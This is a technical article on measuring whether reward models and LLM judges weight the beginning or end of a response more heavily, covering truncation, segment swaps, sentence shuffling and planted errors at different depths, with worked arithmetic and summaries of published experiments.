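Cutting at the end of a sentence removes the most obvious damage from truncation. Li and colleagues went further and used the language model's uncertainty to place the cuts. At each token they computed the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, which is high when many continuations are plausible. High entropy tends to mark the start of a new unit of meaning, so they cut just before it. Scores for these prefixes tracked the full-response scores more closely than scores for fixed-length prefixes did, and they identified the preferred response more accurately. Part of the weak correlation at arbitrary cuts is therefore due to where the cuts fall.

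Full stops may be good enough as boundaries for a test. When Li and colleagues used them in their generation method, GPT-4 rated the resulting responses 7.80 out of 10 on average, against 7.66 with entropy boundaries. Using full stops required more calls to the language model and the reward model, but that matters little in a one-off test.

A response cut at a sentence boundary still lacks an ending. The tester can add the same neutral closing, such as "I hope this helps.", to every prefix and every full response. All the texts then end with the same words, so the model's representations of the final tokens differ only because of the text before them.

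Adding a closing presents an incomplete response, such as half a recipe, as finished. Trying several closings shows whether the result depends on the wording. The tester should also add the closing to the full responses. If it changes their ranking much, it is too disruptive to use.

### Suffixes of equal length

Comparing the first 20% of a response with the last 20% keeps the amount of text the same, which removes most of the length problem. It also makes the value of ρ less important, because under equal weighting both parts should correlate equally with the whole. But a suffix, unlike a prefix, starts without an introduction and may refer to text that has been cut. If the prefix score correlates more strongly with the full score, the model may weight the opening more heavily, or a missing ending may affect its scores less than a missing beginning.

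In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this comparison on mathematics problems. They generated 32 solutions to each problem, removed either the first or the last half of the steps, and recorded the absolute change in the reward. Removing the last half often changed the reward more than removing the first. Deleting the problem statement generally changed it less than either, and deleting all the steps and keeping only the final answer changed it the most.

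Missing endings could explain this apparent conflict with the idea that the opening dominates. The last half of a worked solution normally contains the answer, so removing it leaves the solution unfinished, while removing the first half usually leaves the answer in place. The scorer was also a process reward model, and Xu and colleagues used its score at the last remaining step. Such a model is trained to judge whether the steps so far are correct, so its score at the halfway step measures something different from its score at the end.

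They then tested whether scoring truncated solutions was enough to choose among candidates. A language model wrote eight solutions to each problem, the reward model scored either the full text or one half of it, and the researchers checked the highest-scoring solution's answer. The table shows the average accuracy over four sets of problems, with the accuracy without selection in the last column. The two Skywork models scored solutions from a 7B mathematics model, and the two Llama models scored solutions from a much weaker 1B model.

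| Reward model | Full solution | Last half only | First half only | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 66.2% | 65.5% | 64.2% | 64.4% |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 66.7% | 66.2% | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| Llama process model, 8B | 33.0% | 30.8% | 29.7% | 24.8% |
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 35.2% | 32.2% | 32.6% | 24.8% |

For the three process models, selecting on the last half worked better than selecting on the first. With the Skywork models, selecting on the first half was no better than not selecting at all. But these gaps are only one or two points, and some of the underlying numbers are noisy. On MATH500, one of the four problem sets, selecting with the smaller Skywork model worked better on the first half (87.0%) than on the full solution (84.6%).

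The outcome model was trained on a single label for each solution, which makes it the closest of the four to an ordinary scalar reward model. For this model, the two halves of a solution were almost equally useful, at 32.6% for the first and 32.2% for the second. With four candidates per problem instead of eight, the figures were 30.5% and 29.5%.

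## Segment swaps: exchanging openings and endings

A segment swap exchanges passages between responses or within one. Unlike truncation, it leaves every version the model scores with a beginning and an end. Recombining the halves of a good and a bad response shows how much of the gap between their scores comes from each half. Moving a flawed passage from the front of a response to the back shows whether its position affects the score.

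### Recombining a good and a bad response

Start with two responses to one prompt, a good one (G) and a bad one (B), and cut each into an opening and an ending. The halves combine into four texts, GG, GB, BG and BB, where the first letter gives the source of the opening and the second the source of the ending. GG and BB are the original responses. Some invented scores show the arithmetic:

| | Good ending | Bad ending |
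|---|---|---|
| Good opening | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Bad opening | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Replacing the bad opening with the good one adds 2.6 points if the ending is good and 2.2 points if it is bad. The opening effect is the average of these two gains, and the ending effect is the same calculation for the other half:

opening effect = [(GG − BG) + (GB − BB)] / 2 = (2.6 + 2.2) / 2 = 2.4

ending effect = [(GG − GB) + (BG − BB)] / 2 = (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6

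The interaction measures how much the gain from a good opening depends on the ending:

interaction = (GG − BG) − (GB − BB) = 2.6 − 2.2 = 0.4

The opening and ending effects always add up to the gap between GG and BB, which is 3.0 here, so the opening accounts for 80% of the gap.

The openings may account for 80% of the combined effect because they differ more in quality than the endings do, not because the model gives openings more weight. Suppose human raters put the openings 4 points apart and the endings 1 point apart. The opening effect of 2.4 and the ending effect of 0.6 then both equal 0.6 points of score per point of quality. In that case the model weights the two halves equally, and the 80% comes from the larger quality gap between the openings.

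Some common flaws occur mainly in openings. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers and had their five reward models compare these with incorrect answers that lacked the phrase. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. If a bad response opens with a hedge like this, exchanging openings also moves the hedge and may produce a large opening effect, even if the model penalises hedges equally wherever they appear. Fein and colleagues always put the phrase first, so their figures don't measure its effect at the end of a response.

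Holding the content constant is easier than relying on human ratings of the separate halves. Those ratings can help, as in the example above, but they contain errors of their own, and raters may have as much trouble judging half a response as a reward model does.

### Moving one damaged part

The slot swap requires a response whose parts can go in any order, such as a set of separate tips or a collection of product reviews. In a response with five tips for a first marathon, for example, the tester damages one tip, perhaps by changing "increase your distance gradually" to "double your distance every week". The tester then scores the response twice, once with the damaged tip first and once with it last. Both versions contain the same five tips, with only the first and last swapped.

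Comparing only those two scores would still be a mistake, because the model may have a preference about the order of the undamaged tips. Perhaps the marathon advice reads better when it starts with distance. The tester therefore scores the intact response in both orders as well. More invented scores:

| | Tip first | Tip last |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Damaged | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Cost of the damage | 1.2 | 0.5 |

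The estimate for one response is the difference between the two costs:

δ = (intact first − damaged first) − (intact last − damaged last) = 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7

δ is positive when damage lowers the score more at the front of the response than at the back, and negative when the reverse is true. The two damaged versions differ by only 0.4 points, but this understates the effect because this model scores the intact response 0.3 points higher when the distance tip comes first.

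One response proves little, so the tester repeats this for n responses and averages. The paired test divides the average by its standard error:

t = mean(δ) / (s / √n)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the n values of δ. With 200 responses, a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 1.5, t is about 2.8 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.51. A tester would need about 200 responses for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size. If a few extreme values dominate the average, a permutation test is safer. It randomly flips the signs of the δ values thousands of times and counts how often the resulting mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

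If the tester damages several tips in one response, their values are not independent, and averaging them first gives one δ per response. The damaged tip should come from the original first slot in half the responses and from the original last slot in the other half. Otherwise "damaged tip first" would always coincide with the author's original order.

*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) used a similar difference to study LLM judges that score how alike two documents are. The documents differed in one sentence, and the measure was the judge's mean score with that sentence in the second half minus its mean score with the sentence in the first half. As with δ, a positive value means that earlier changes lower the score more. The paper also compared the full score distributions in 42 separate tests across judges and types of text. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of 42 tests would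 come out significant by chance, so that many tests require a stricter threshold.

The size of δ also depends on the scale of the model's scores, so dividing it by the model's average gap between chosen and rejected responses makes results from different models easier to compare. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench test set, Fein and colleagues found that this gap was 10.68 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.81 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. A δ of 0.30 is about 3% of the gap for the Skywork model and 11% for the AllenAI model.

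A clear δ shows that position affects the score, but the effect isn't necessarily a fault, since readers often take the first tip in a list to be the most important. This implied ranking is weaker in product reviews. The slot swap also can't be used on arguments or stories, because their parts have a fixed order. The two-by-two recombination can still be tried on them, although splicing does more damage to such texts.

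### Moving the answer in a worked solution

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) combines both kinds of swap and provides good examples of controls for each, although it tests language models rather than reward models. Garcia gave the models grade-school mathematics problems together with a ready-made chain of reasoning, and recorded whether their answers were right or wrong instead of a quality score.

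The two-by-two experiment crossed correct or corrupted reasoning with a correct or wrong final answer line. The table gives the share of problems each model answered correctly.

| Reasoning | Final answer line | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

For the 3B model, the formulas above give an effect of 76.5 points for the answer line and 21.5 for the reasoning. The answer line at the end therefore accounts for 78% of the total gap, nearly the reverse of the invented example. Again, this share doesn't separate the effect of position from that of content. The answer line states the answer outright, so a model might copy it wherever the line appeared in the text.

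Garcia then moved the line. When it stated the correct answer, accuracy was 0.94 with the line last, 0.53 with it in the middle and 0.15 with it first, on 500 problems for each placement. When it stated a wrong answer, the model repeated that answer on 39% of problems with the line last, 1% with it in the middle and 5% with it first. The statement was the same each time, so its position affected the result.

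A further control replaced the wrong last line with "The computation above confirms the reasoning." On 100 problems, this cut the rate of wrong answers matching the planted one from 32% to zero. Garcia concludes that the line's content caused the effect, not its position at the end. But a rate near zero was almost guaranteed, because the filler sentence has no wrong number to repeat. The control does show that a last line without such content doesn't have this effect. Together with the drop from 39% to 5% when the wrong line moved to the front, the results suggest that content and position both matter.

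The 0.15 is harder to explain. In a separate test on 500 problems, Garcia replaced the answer line with one of three neutral sentences, and accuracy was between 61% and 75%. Stating the correct answer first was much worse than not stating it at all, so moving the line must have done something besides taking the answer away from the end. The model may have copied whichever number now came last, which would be an intermediate result.

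Garcia also tried putting the answer in a header above the question and leaving out the final line. Qwen 2.5 7B answered correctly 93% of the time when the header gave the correct answer and 94% when it gave a wrong one. So "answer first" gave 15% in one format and 93% in another, although the two experiments may have used different models. Someone who tested only one format could have badly misjudged how much moving the answer mattered.

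Garcia also measured how often models found the answer from the question alone. Qwen 2.5 3B did so about 6% of the time. Without that baseline, a model that ignored the reasoning would look robust to errors anywhere in it. The slot swap needs a similar check, because if the damage to a tip barely lowers the score in either place, δ will be close to zero whatever weights the model uses. In that case, the tester needs to introduce a more serious flaw.

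The results also depend on model size. On the same 100 problems, Qwen 2.5 7B repeated a wrong final answer 59% of the time, while the 32B version did so once.

### Traces of the splice

Cutting and rejoining text leaves traces that can change a score on their own. In the two-by-two design, only GB and BG have a seam. If the seam lowers both scores by the same amount, it cancels out of the opening and ending effects but adds twice that amount to the interaction. In the invented example, a drop of 0.2 points per seam would produce the whole interaction of 0.4.

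Unequal seams are worse because they bias the opening and ending effects in opposite directions. A good ending may rely on a method that the bad opening never described, while the bad ending is too vague to refer back to anything. If BG (bad opening, good ending) therefore loses one point more than GB (good opening, bad ending), the estimated opening effect is half a point too high and the estimated ending effect is half a point too low.

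Sham edits measure these costs. A sham edit leaves the same traces as the real one without the change in quality that the tester wants to study. For the seam as a whole, take two good responses to the prompt and exchange their endings. Each half appears once in the originals and once in the splices, so differences in quality between the halves cancel, and the average fall in score is the cost of splicing. Particular artefacts need more specific shams:

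| Artefact | Example | Sham edit |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reference | The ending mentions "the second method", but the new opening describes only one | Use an equally good opening that also describes only one method |
| Repeated introduction | Both halves define the same term | Repeat the definition at the same point in an intact response |
| Contradiction at the seam | The opening recommends renting and the ending explains how to buy | Join halves of two good responses that reach different conclusions, and compare with two that agree |
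| Unequal lengths | One opening has 300 tokens and the other has 150 | Rewrite an opening to the other length with the same claims, and keep its own ending |

If a sham swap moves the score by nearly as much as the real swap, the tester should choose different cutting points or different responses. Subtracting a small sham effect is reasonable, but a large one probably varies between splices.

Contradictions need particular care with models that score reasoning. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, the paper by Xu and colleagues that cut mathematics solutions in half, also paired solutions with the wrong questions and changed the numbers in questions, to test how far the scores depended on the question and solution fitting together. The title states the paper's conclusion. A model that scores consistency could mark down both GB and BG because their halves disagree, however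 good each half is.

Length can raise or lower the score. Fein and colleagues rewrote correct mathematics solutions from an average of 171 words to 477 and measured how often reward models ranked them above incorrect solutions. With the longer versions, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and rose from 49.5% to 83.7% for the older DeBERTa model. The tester therefore has to run the length sham on each model separately.

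A linking phrase that a tester adds to hide a seam might itself lower the score. In an illustration by Nikulkov, a modified reward model scored three correct answers to a question about the capital of Italy, and it rated "Rome" higher than both "It is Rome" and "Rome, also known as The Eternal City".

Asking a language model to smooth the seam is even riskier. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested how reward models respond to edits that should not change which of two responses is better. Paraphrasing the prompt and both responses lowered a conventionally trained reward model's accuracy by 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the task type. If a tester paraphrases GB and BG, GG and BB need to be paraphrased too.

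A sham replacement can distort results even when its wording looks neutral. Garcia first replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5 7B then gave the right number with the wrong sign on 94 of 100 problems, and its accuracy was 6%. Corrupting the last part of the chain raised accuracy to 16%, which, taken at face value, would mean that errors at the end of a solution help. When the replacement was "The calculation above gives the result.", accuracy without any corruption rose to 27%. Testing several wordings on intact text would catch a problem like this early.

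The slot swap avoids many of these difficulties because the intact tip moves as well. If a tip that starts with "Finally," ends up first, the odd wording appears in both the intact and the damaged version, so its effect on the score cancels in δ. List numbers should stay with the slot, not move with the tip. Exchanging a long tip with a short one also shifts the three tips between them, but choosing tips of similar length solves this.

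### Swap experiments on scorers

No published study appears to have run the two-by-two recombination or the slot swap on long responses with a scalar reward model. Fein and colleagues tested option order, but they moved text in the prompt rather than in the response.

The closest experiment is one of the 28 transformations in *reWordBench*, which Wu and colleagues built by altering pairs from RewardBench. For Python problems, they joined the chosen and rejected code in both orders, so one response starts with the chosen code and the other with the rejected code. Each code sample ends with a return statement, so the second piece never runs, and the response that starts with the chosen code is still better. The benchmark covers seven scalar models and three LLM judges.

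If a score were a weighted sum of the quality of the two pieces, with weight w₁ on the first place and w₂ on the second, the difference between the responses would be

r(chosen, rejected) − r(rejected, chosen) = (w₁ − w₂) · (q_chosen − q_rejected).

Equal weights would give a score difference of zero, so this arrangement is a good test of position for text whose order doesn't matter, but order matters in code. A higher score for the chosen-first version may reflect the fact that the second piece never runs after the return statement, or it may reflect a greater weight on openings. Consistently higher scores for the other version would be more informative, because they would be wrong about the code and would suggest that the ending counts for more. Wu and colleagues designed the transformation to test robustness and didn't try to separate these explanations. Joining two complete product reviews,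 one useful and one useless, would avoid the problem with the return statement.

*On Psychology of AI* (2025) ran a small experiment of this kind with LLM judges, asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to rate job candidates from 1 to 5, one at a time. Both candidates in each pair had the same characteristics, listed with the positive ones first for one candidate and the negative ones first for the other. ChatGPT and Claude usually gave both candidates the same rating. When the ratings differed, all three models tended to favour the candidate whose positive traits came last. Gemini rated that candidate higher more often than it gave equal ratings.

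The direction of the effect is consistent with the end of the text having more weight, but the descriptions were short lists of adjectives, very different from a 2,000-token response. The many ties from ChatGPT and Claude are weak evidence that order had no effect on them, because a scale of only five points could hide small differences.

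## Sentence reversal and shuffling: does order matter to the score?

Reversing or shuffling the sentences of a response changes their positions but keeps every word, so a preference for long texts can't explain a change in the score, as it can with truncation. But most texts make less sense in a different order, so the change may come from position, from lost coherence or from both. The tester needs extra versions of the text to separate these effects.

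### Ways to reorder a response

The tester splits a response into sentences, reorders them without changing their wording, and scores the result with the same prompt. Plain paragraphs work best, because reordering a response with headings would put many sentences under the wrong heading. Code blocks and tables should move as single units.

Full reversal puts all the sentences in the opposite order. A random shuffle puts them in random order, and the tester should draw about twenty shuffles per response because any one of them may disrupt the response very little. A block shuffle keeps runs of several sentences together and rearranges the runs. A neighbour swap exchanges two adjacent sentences and leaves the rest in place.

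Kendall's tau, a rank correlation from 1938, measures how far a new order departs from the old one. Take every possible pair of sentences and count the pairs that are still in their original order (C) and the pairs that are now the other way round (D). Then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

The original order has a τ of 1, full reversal has −1, and random shuffles average 0. The table gives values for a 20-sentence response. The last column counts surviving joins, or places where a sentence still directly follows the one it originally followed.

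| Edit | Kendall's tau | Original joins left, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap of two neighbours in the middle | 0.99 | 16 |
| Random shuffle of four five-sentence blocks | 0.21 on average | 16 or more |
| Random shuffle of all sentences | 0 on average | about 1 on average |
| Four five-sentence blocks in reverse order | −0.58 | 16 |
| Full reversal | −1 | 0 |

Reversing the order of the four blocks breaks three joins between sentences, as does swapping two neighbouring sentences. But the reversal moves the opening block to the end, while the swap moves each sentence only one place. If the score is sensitive only to awkward transitions, both edits should lower it about equally. A much larger change under block reversal would suggest that the content's position affects the score, or that the score depends on how the argument connects over longer distances.

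Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, shuffle the steps of a language model's written reasoning and measure how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. They look for shuffles with a τ of 0.3 or less, so that none stays too close to the original order. They prefer reordering to truncation and planted errors because it preserves the content of each step. As a check, they inserted a sentence that gave away the answer at different points in the reasoning. Depending on the sentence's position, a truncation measure ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, a planted-error measure from 0.36 to 0.54, and their own from 0.07 to 0.12. Their measure has the narrowest range, but its values are also much lower. Its highest value is 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 2.7 times for truncation and 1.5 times for planted errors, so it has a clear advantage over truncation but a doubtful one over planted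 errors.

### When the score stays the same

Reversing the sentences of a response can leave its score unchanged even when the scorer depends entirely on the opening. Suppose a careful reader would rate the six sentences of an essay on school uniforms 4, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 4. One scorer averages all six ratings, so order doesn't affect its score. Another averages only the first two. Both give the essay a 3. The reversed essay opens with the original sixth and fifth sentences, rated 4 and 2, so both scorers give it a 3 again.

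Random shuffles do separate them. The first scorer always gives 3, while the second gives anything from 2 to 4, depending on which sentences land at the front. Its average over all orders is still 3, so the tester has to look at the spread. If a score is the sum of each sentence's quality q multiplied by the weight w of its place, the variance of the score over all orders of n sentences is

Σ(w − mean w)² · Σ(q − mean q)² / (n − 1).

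For the second scorer this gives a standard deviation of about 0.52. The variance is zero if every position has the same weight or every sentence is equally good. Full reversal can also miss position effects that random shuffling can detect. For example, a scorer that weights the first and last sentences equally and ignores the middle will give any response the same score before and after reversal.

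Loss of coherence also adds to the spread, since some shuffles are more confusing than others. The tester can reduce this problem by comparing only the shuffled versions with one another. All of them are scrambled, so the penalty for scrambling should mostly cancel. If the score tends to be higher when the strongest sentences are near the front, the front probably has more weight. This result describes how the model scores scrambled text, which may not be how it scores ordinary text.

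#### Essay scorers

Automatic essay scorers, which schools and testing companies use to mark students' writing, are the longest-studied pointwise scorers. *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) tested three of them on high school students' essays, with 100 essays for each of eight prompts. Shuffling the sentences changed scores by 10% for SkipFlow, which was designed to capture an essay's flow. Scores changed by 2% for MANN, which compares an essay with stored examples of each grade, and by 3% for a scorer based on the language model BERT.

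Among the essays whose scores changed, almost half scored higher after shuffling. Two language-testing experts compared samples of the altered essays with the originals and agreed that the scores should have dropped. Singla and colleagues conclude that the scorers had become bag-of-words models, which respond to the words in a text but not to their order. In one example, they kept only 40% of an essay's words and shuffled them. SkipFlow, MANN and the BERT scorer had given the full essay 25, 16 and 4 out of 30, and they gave the shuffled version 26, 15 and 5.

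Bag-of-words scoring explains the small changes for MANN and BERT better than it explains SkipFlow's 10%. An earlier paper, *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (Parekh, Singla et al., 2020), estimated how much each word contributed to the score. In its sample essay, SkipFlow's score came from roughly the first 30% of the text, while MANN's drew on the whole essay. If SkipFlow relies on the opening, shuffling changes which sentences it relies on, so its scores should move more than the other models'. They should also rise about as often as they fall, because the new opening sentences are about as likely to be better as worse.

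SkipFlow probably didn't rely entirely on the opening. On one prompt, Parekh and colleagues deleted the 60% of words with the lowest estimated contributions, and its score fell for 63% of essays, by an average of 7.4% of the score range. If nothing after the first 30% had counted, those deletions should have barely changed the scores. Also, four of the eight prompts in the shuffling figures drew responses averaging only four to eight sentences, which leaves little to shuffle.

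#### Language models that can read scrambled text

These essay scorers are much worse at interpreting text than the language models behind current reward models. An unchanged score from a current model could mean that it recovered the meaning of the shuffled text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of written reasoning and tested whether language models could still extract the answer. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, shuffling lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 91.33% to 90.94% and left OLMo-3.1-32B's at 78.00%.

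Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, found similar tolerance in a marking system built on GPT-5 models, although they tested spelling, not sentence order. When they altered each character with 30% probability, making the text barely legible, the average mark fell only from 3.11 to 2.98 on a scale of 1 to 5.

A reward model that can identify an introduction wherever it appears might give it the most weight even when it comes last. The score would then depend more on a passage's role than on its position, so reordering would hardly change the score.

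### When the score drops

A short bread recipe might read: "Mix flour, water, yeast and salt. Leave the dough to rise for an hour. Then shape it into a loaf. Finally, bake it for 35 minutes." Reversed, it starts with "Finally, bake it for 35 minutes." Two scorers might each take three points off the reversed version for different reasons. One penalises the impossible order of the steps, since dough can't be baked before it is mixed. The other penalises any text that opens with "Finally" or with an "it" that refers to nothing.

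To tell them apart, the tester deletes "Then" and "Finally" and replaces each "it" with "the dough", in both orders. Some invented scores show the result:

| Version of the recipe | Scorer that follows the sense | Scorer that detects scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Reversed | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cues removed, original order | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Cues removed, reversed | 2.1 | 4.8 |

The sham edit in the third row confirms that removing the cues alone lowers the score only slightly. In the last row, the second scorer's score no longer reflects any problem with the text.

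Reversal will also lower the average score, even for texts whose order doesn't matter, if responses tend to put their best material first and the model gives the front extra weight. Moving one damaged passage, as in the slot swap, avoids this confusion.

#### The 2020 summarisation models

Sentence order affected the scores from OpenAI's 2020 reward models, which rated short summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI compared summaries with shuffled versions of themselves. In one check, the summary was the first three sentences of the post, and in another it was three random sentences in their original order. The table shows how often the original scored higher, and includes a check in which the people in the summary swapped roles.

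| Original compared with | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Three random sentences, shuffled | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Summary with roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. A random shuffle of three sentences restores the original order one time in six, so if OpenAI kept those cases and counted each as half correct, a perfect scorer would reach only about 92%. The larger model was clearly sensitive to order, but far less than it was to changes in who did what.

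Three random sentences have little flow to disrupt, yet the larger model scored their original order higher just as often. It may have responded to chronology, or to cues such as an "it" in the first sentence. It may also have given more weight to the first sentence, if the earlier parts of a post usually make better summary material. The percentages measure how often the original order won, not how far the score dropped, so they can't show which explanation is right. They also aren't comparable with the essay scorers' 10%, 2% and 3%, which measure changes in the score.

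#### Detecting shuffled text

Researchers have long used the shuffle test to check whether a model can recognise coherent writing. The model sees a document and a copy with its sentences in random order, and has to pick the original. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, an encoder model, directly on this task and reached 97.8% accuracy on newspaper articles. They argue that the model had probably learned to spot features specific to shuffled text, and cite earlier work in which better results on the test didn't lead to better rankings of generated summaries.

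They therefore propose testing only models that have never trained on shuffled text. The same condition makes sense for a reward model, because if its developers created rejected responses by scrambling good ones, a large drop in score under shuffling shows only that the training worked.

Laban and colleagues also made the test harder by shuffling blocks of sentences. They used GPT-2 medium without training it on the task and labeled the version it gave a lower probability as shuffled. The table shows accuracy by block size.

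| | Single sentences | Blocks of three | Blocks of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers, news | 97.5% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-2 medium, news | 95.3% | 89.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-2 medium, legislation | 98.7% | 96.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, Reddit stories | 89.5% | 66.1% | 53.8% |

On news, the only kind of text the humans read, the model's accuracy fell by 10 points and the humans' by 3.5. The paper instead compares the humans' accuracy of around 95% with the model's fall to 77.9%, which is an average over all three kinds of text. The model's fall to 53.8% on Reddit stories is more informative, because that is close to guessing. The model must have relied heavily there on the links between adjacent sentences, most of which remain when the blocks are large.

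A tester can use the same series of block sizes on a reward model. If shuffling single sentences lowers the score sharply but shuffling blocks of five sentences hardly lowers it, the model is reacting to broken transitions. Shuffling large blocks still moves the opening away from the front, so a strong position effect should change the score at every block size.

### Order in current models

No one seems to have published a reversal test of a current scalar reward model on long responses. There is better evidence on whether a current language model represents order in the last token's hidden state, which a scalar reward model would use to compute its score. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a measure called CHORD. It puts each text into a prompt that mentions "its coherence and ordering of its ideas", takes the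 hidden state at the last token of an unmodified language model, and measures how far a collection of texts differs from human writing. They started with 500 human-written passages of 100 to 400 words and made two altered sets, one with the sentences shuffled and one with paraphrases that kept the meaning, which serve as the sham edit. Differences are measured in standard deviations of the differences that arise by chance between two sets of human texts.

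| Measure | Shuffled sentences | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency entropy | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| MAUVE with GPT-2 features | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| CHORD with Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6 | 3.3 |
| CHORD with Qwen3.5 27B | 358 | 6.0 |

Entropy depends only on how often each word occurs, so shuffling cannot change it. MAUVE, an older way of comparing collections of text, gives a figure of 24.5 for shuffling, but harmless paraphrasing moved it further, so the figure does not by itself show strong sensitivity to order. A reward-model test without a paraphrasing control could mislead in the same way.

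The CHORD rows show that information about order reaches the last token, even in an 8B model of the kind developers often use as a backbone, so a scoring head could use it. They don't show that trained heads do, because the prompt was about ordering and the measure compares whole collections, where small differences in individual texts can add up to a clear signal.

An LLM judge's score can also depend on how its instructions are worded. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured this effect, and 14 of the 16 judges with complete results were least consistent across wordings when they rated coherence. Most of the extra inconsistency came from the five-point scale used for coherence, which gives a judge's ratings more ways to differ. A shuffled response that drops from 4 to 3 under one set of instructions may stay at 4 under another, so the tester should repeat the comparison with several wordings.

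### Swapping neighbours at different depths

Swapping one pair of adjacent sentences at a time can show how much the score depends on order at each position. Reversal and random shuffling can't, because they disturb the whole response at once. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See et al., 2019) used such swaps on the first 15 sentences of each story in a large collection, producing 14 altered versions per story, each with a different adjacent pair swapped. A small GPT-2 model, trained further on such stories, gave the original a higher probability than all 14 altered versions for about 98% of stories.

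See and colleagues then ranked the 14 versions by probability. GPT-2 assigned higher probability to versions with swaps among the first few sentences than to those with later swaps, so it was less sensitive to disorder at the beginning. An older story-writing model showed a weaker version of the same pattern. They suggest that GPT-2 makes stronger use of context, and so becomes more sensitive as the preceding text builds up.

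The same 14 edits would show how much a reward model's score drops for a swap at each depth, with almost no change to the text. But See and colleagues also note that misplaced sentences may be inherently harder to detect at the start. Two opening sentences that set the scene can often trade places without harm, while a swap in the middle of the action may put an effect before its cause. A reward model that weights all positions equally could therefore still show larger drops for later swaps. To correct for this, the tester could ask human readers to pick out the altered version at each depth, then compare the model's score drops only on swaps that the readers found equally noticeable.

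## One planted error at different depths

The planted-error test adds a single flaw to a response, such as a false date or harmful advice, and repeats this at different depths. Some papers call it a needle-in-a-haystack test. It suits reports and arguments because the surrounding text stays in order. By contrast, the slot swap needs parts that can go anywhere, and sentence reversal disturbs the whole response.

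### Why both copies need an insertion

Suppose a tester adds "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1789" to a long guide to Paris, once near the start and once near the end. If the score drops, the cause may be the false date or just an extra sentence breaking the paragraph's flow. To separate the two, the tester makes a second copy with "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" in the same place, so that the copies differ only in the date.

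The interruption can cost more at one depth than at another, which may even reverse the result. In these invented scores, the original guide gets 5.0:

| | Near the start | Near the end |
|---|---|---|
| True sentence inserted | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| False sentence inserted | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Loss compared with the original guide | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Loss compared with the true sentence | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The false date itself lowers the score more near the end than near the beginning. Comparing the false copies with the original suggests the opposite, because the early error also breaks up the introduction, which causes most of the early loss. The neutral last line in Garcia's mathematics experiment was a looser control of this kind, because it differed from the wrong answer line in more than whether it was true.

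It helps to put each flaw from a fixed set at every depth, so that the late errors aren't simply worse sentences than the early ones. Errors matched this way can still differ in seriousness, since an early one can undermine more of what follows.

### Accuracy by depth and score loss by depth

A tester can summarise the results at depth p in two ways:

accuracy(p) = share of pairs in which the true copy scores higher than the false copy

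loss(p) = average of (score of the true copy − score of the false copy)

Accuracy counts how often the scorer ranks the two copies correctly, and loss measures by how many points. They can point in opposite directions because accuracy also depends on how much the score difference varies from one response to the next. If the differences are normally distributed with standard deviation s, then

accuracy(p) = Φ(loss(p) / s(p)),

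where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose early errors cost 1.0 point on average with a standard deviation of 2.0, and late errors cost 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 0.4. Accuracy is then Φ(0.5), or 69%, for the early errors and Φ(1.25), or 89%, for the late ones. This scorer takes twice as many points off for an early error but catches late errors more reliably.

Such a difference in variation is plausible for a scalar reward model. With causal attention, an error near the start can change the hidden state at every later token, which may shift the score for reasons unrelated to the error. An error near the end leaves most hidden states unchanged.

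Obvious errors cause a different problem. If a scorer gives the response with a bomb-making instruction the lower score in every pair, accuracy is 100% at all depths, even if the instruction lowers the score by eight points in one place and two in another. Accuracy alone therefore cannot test the weighting claim, that changing the opening moves the score more than an equal change later.

### The test in Long-form RewardBench

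Huang and colleagues ran the most direct published test of this kind on a scalar reward model, as part of *Long-form RewardBench* (March 2026). They randomly drew 100 instructions from the benchmark, excluding mathematics problems because an inserted error would disrupt the reasoning. For each instruction, Gemini 2.5 wrote responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

The researchers then made the rejected copy by inserting either a false statement or harmful content, and put a similar but correct or harmless statement at the same place in the chosen copy. GPT-4o wrote the factual statements to fit the surrounding text, and the harmful content came from a prepared list of phrases. The researchers spaced the insertion points evenly through each response, one for every 1,000 tokens.

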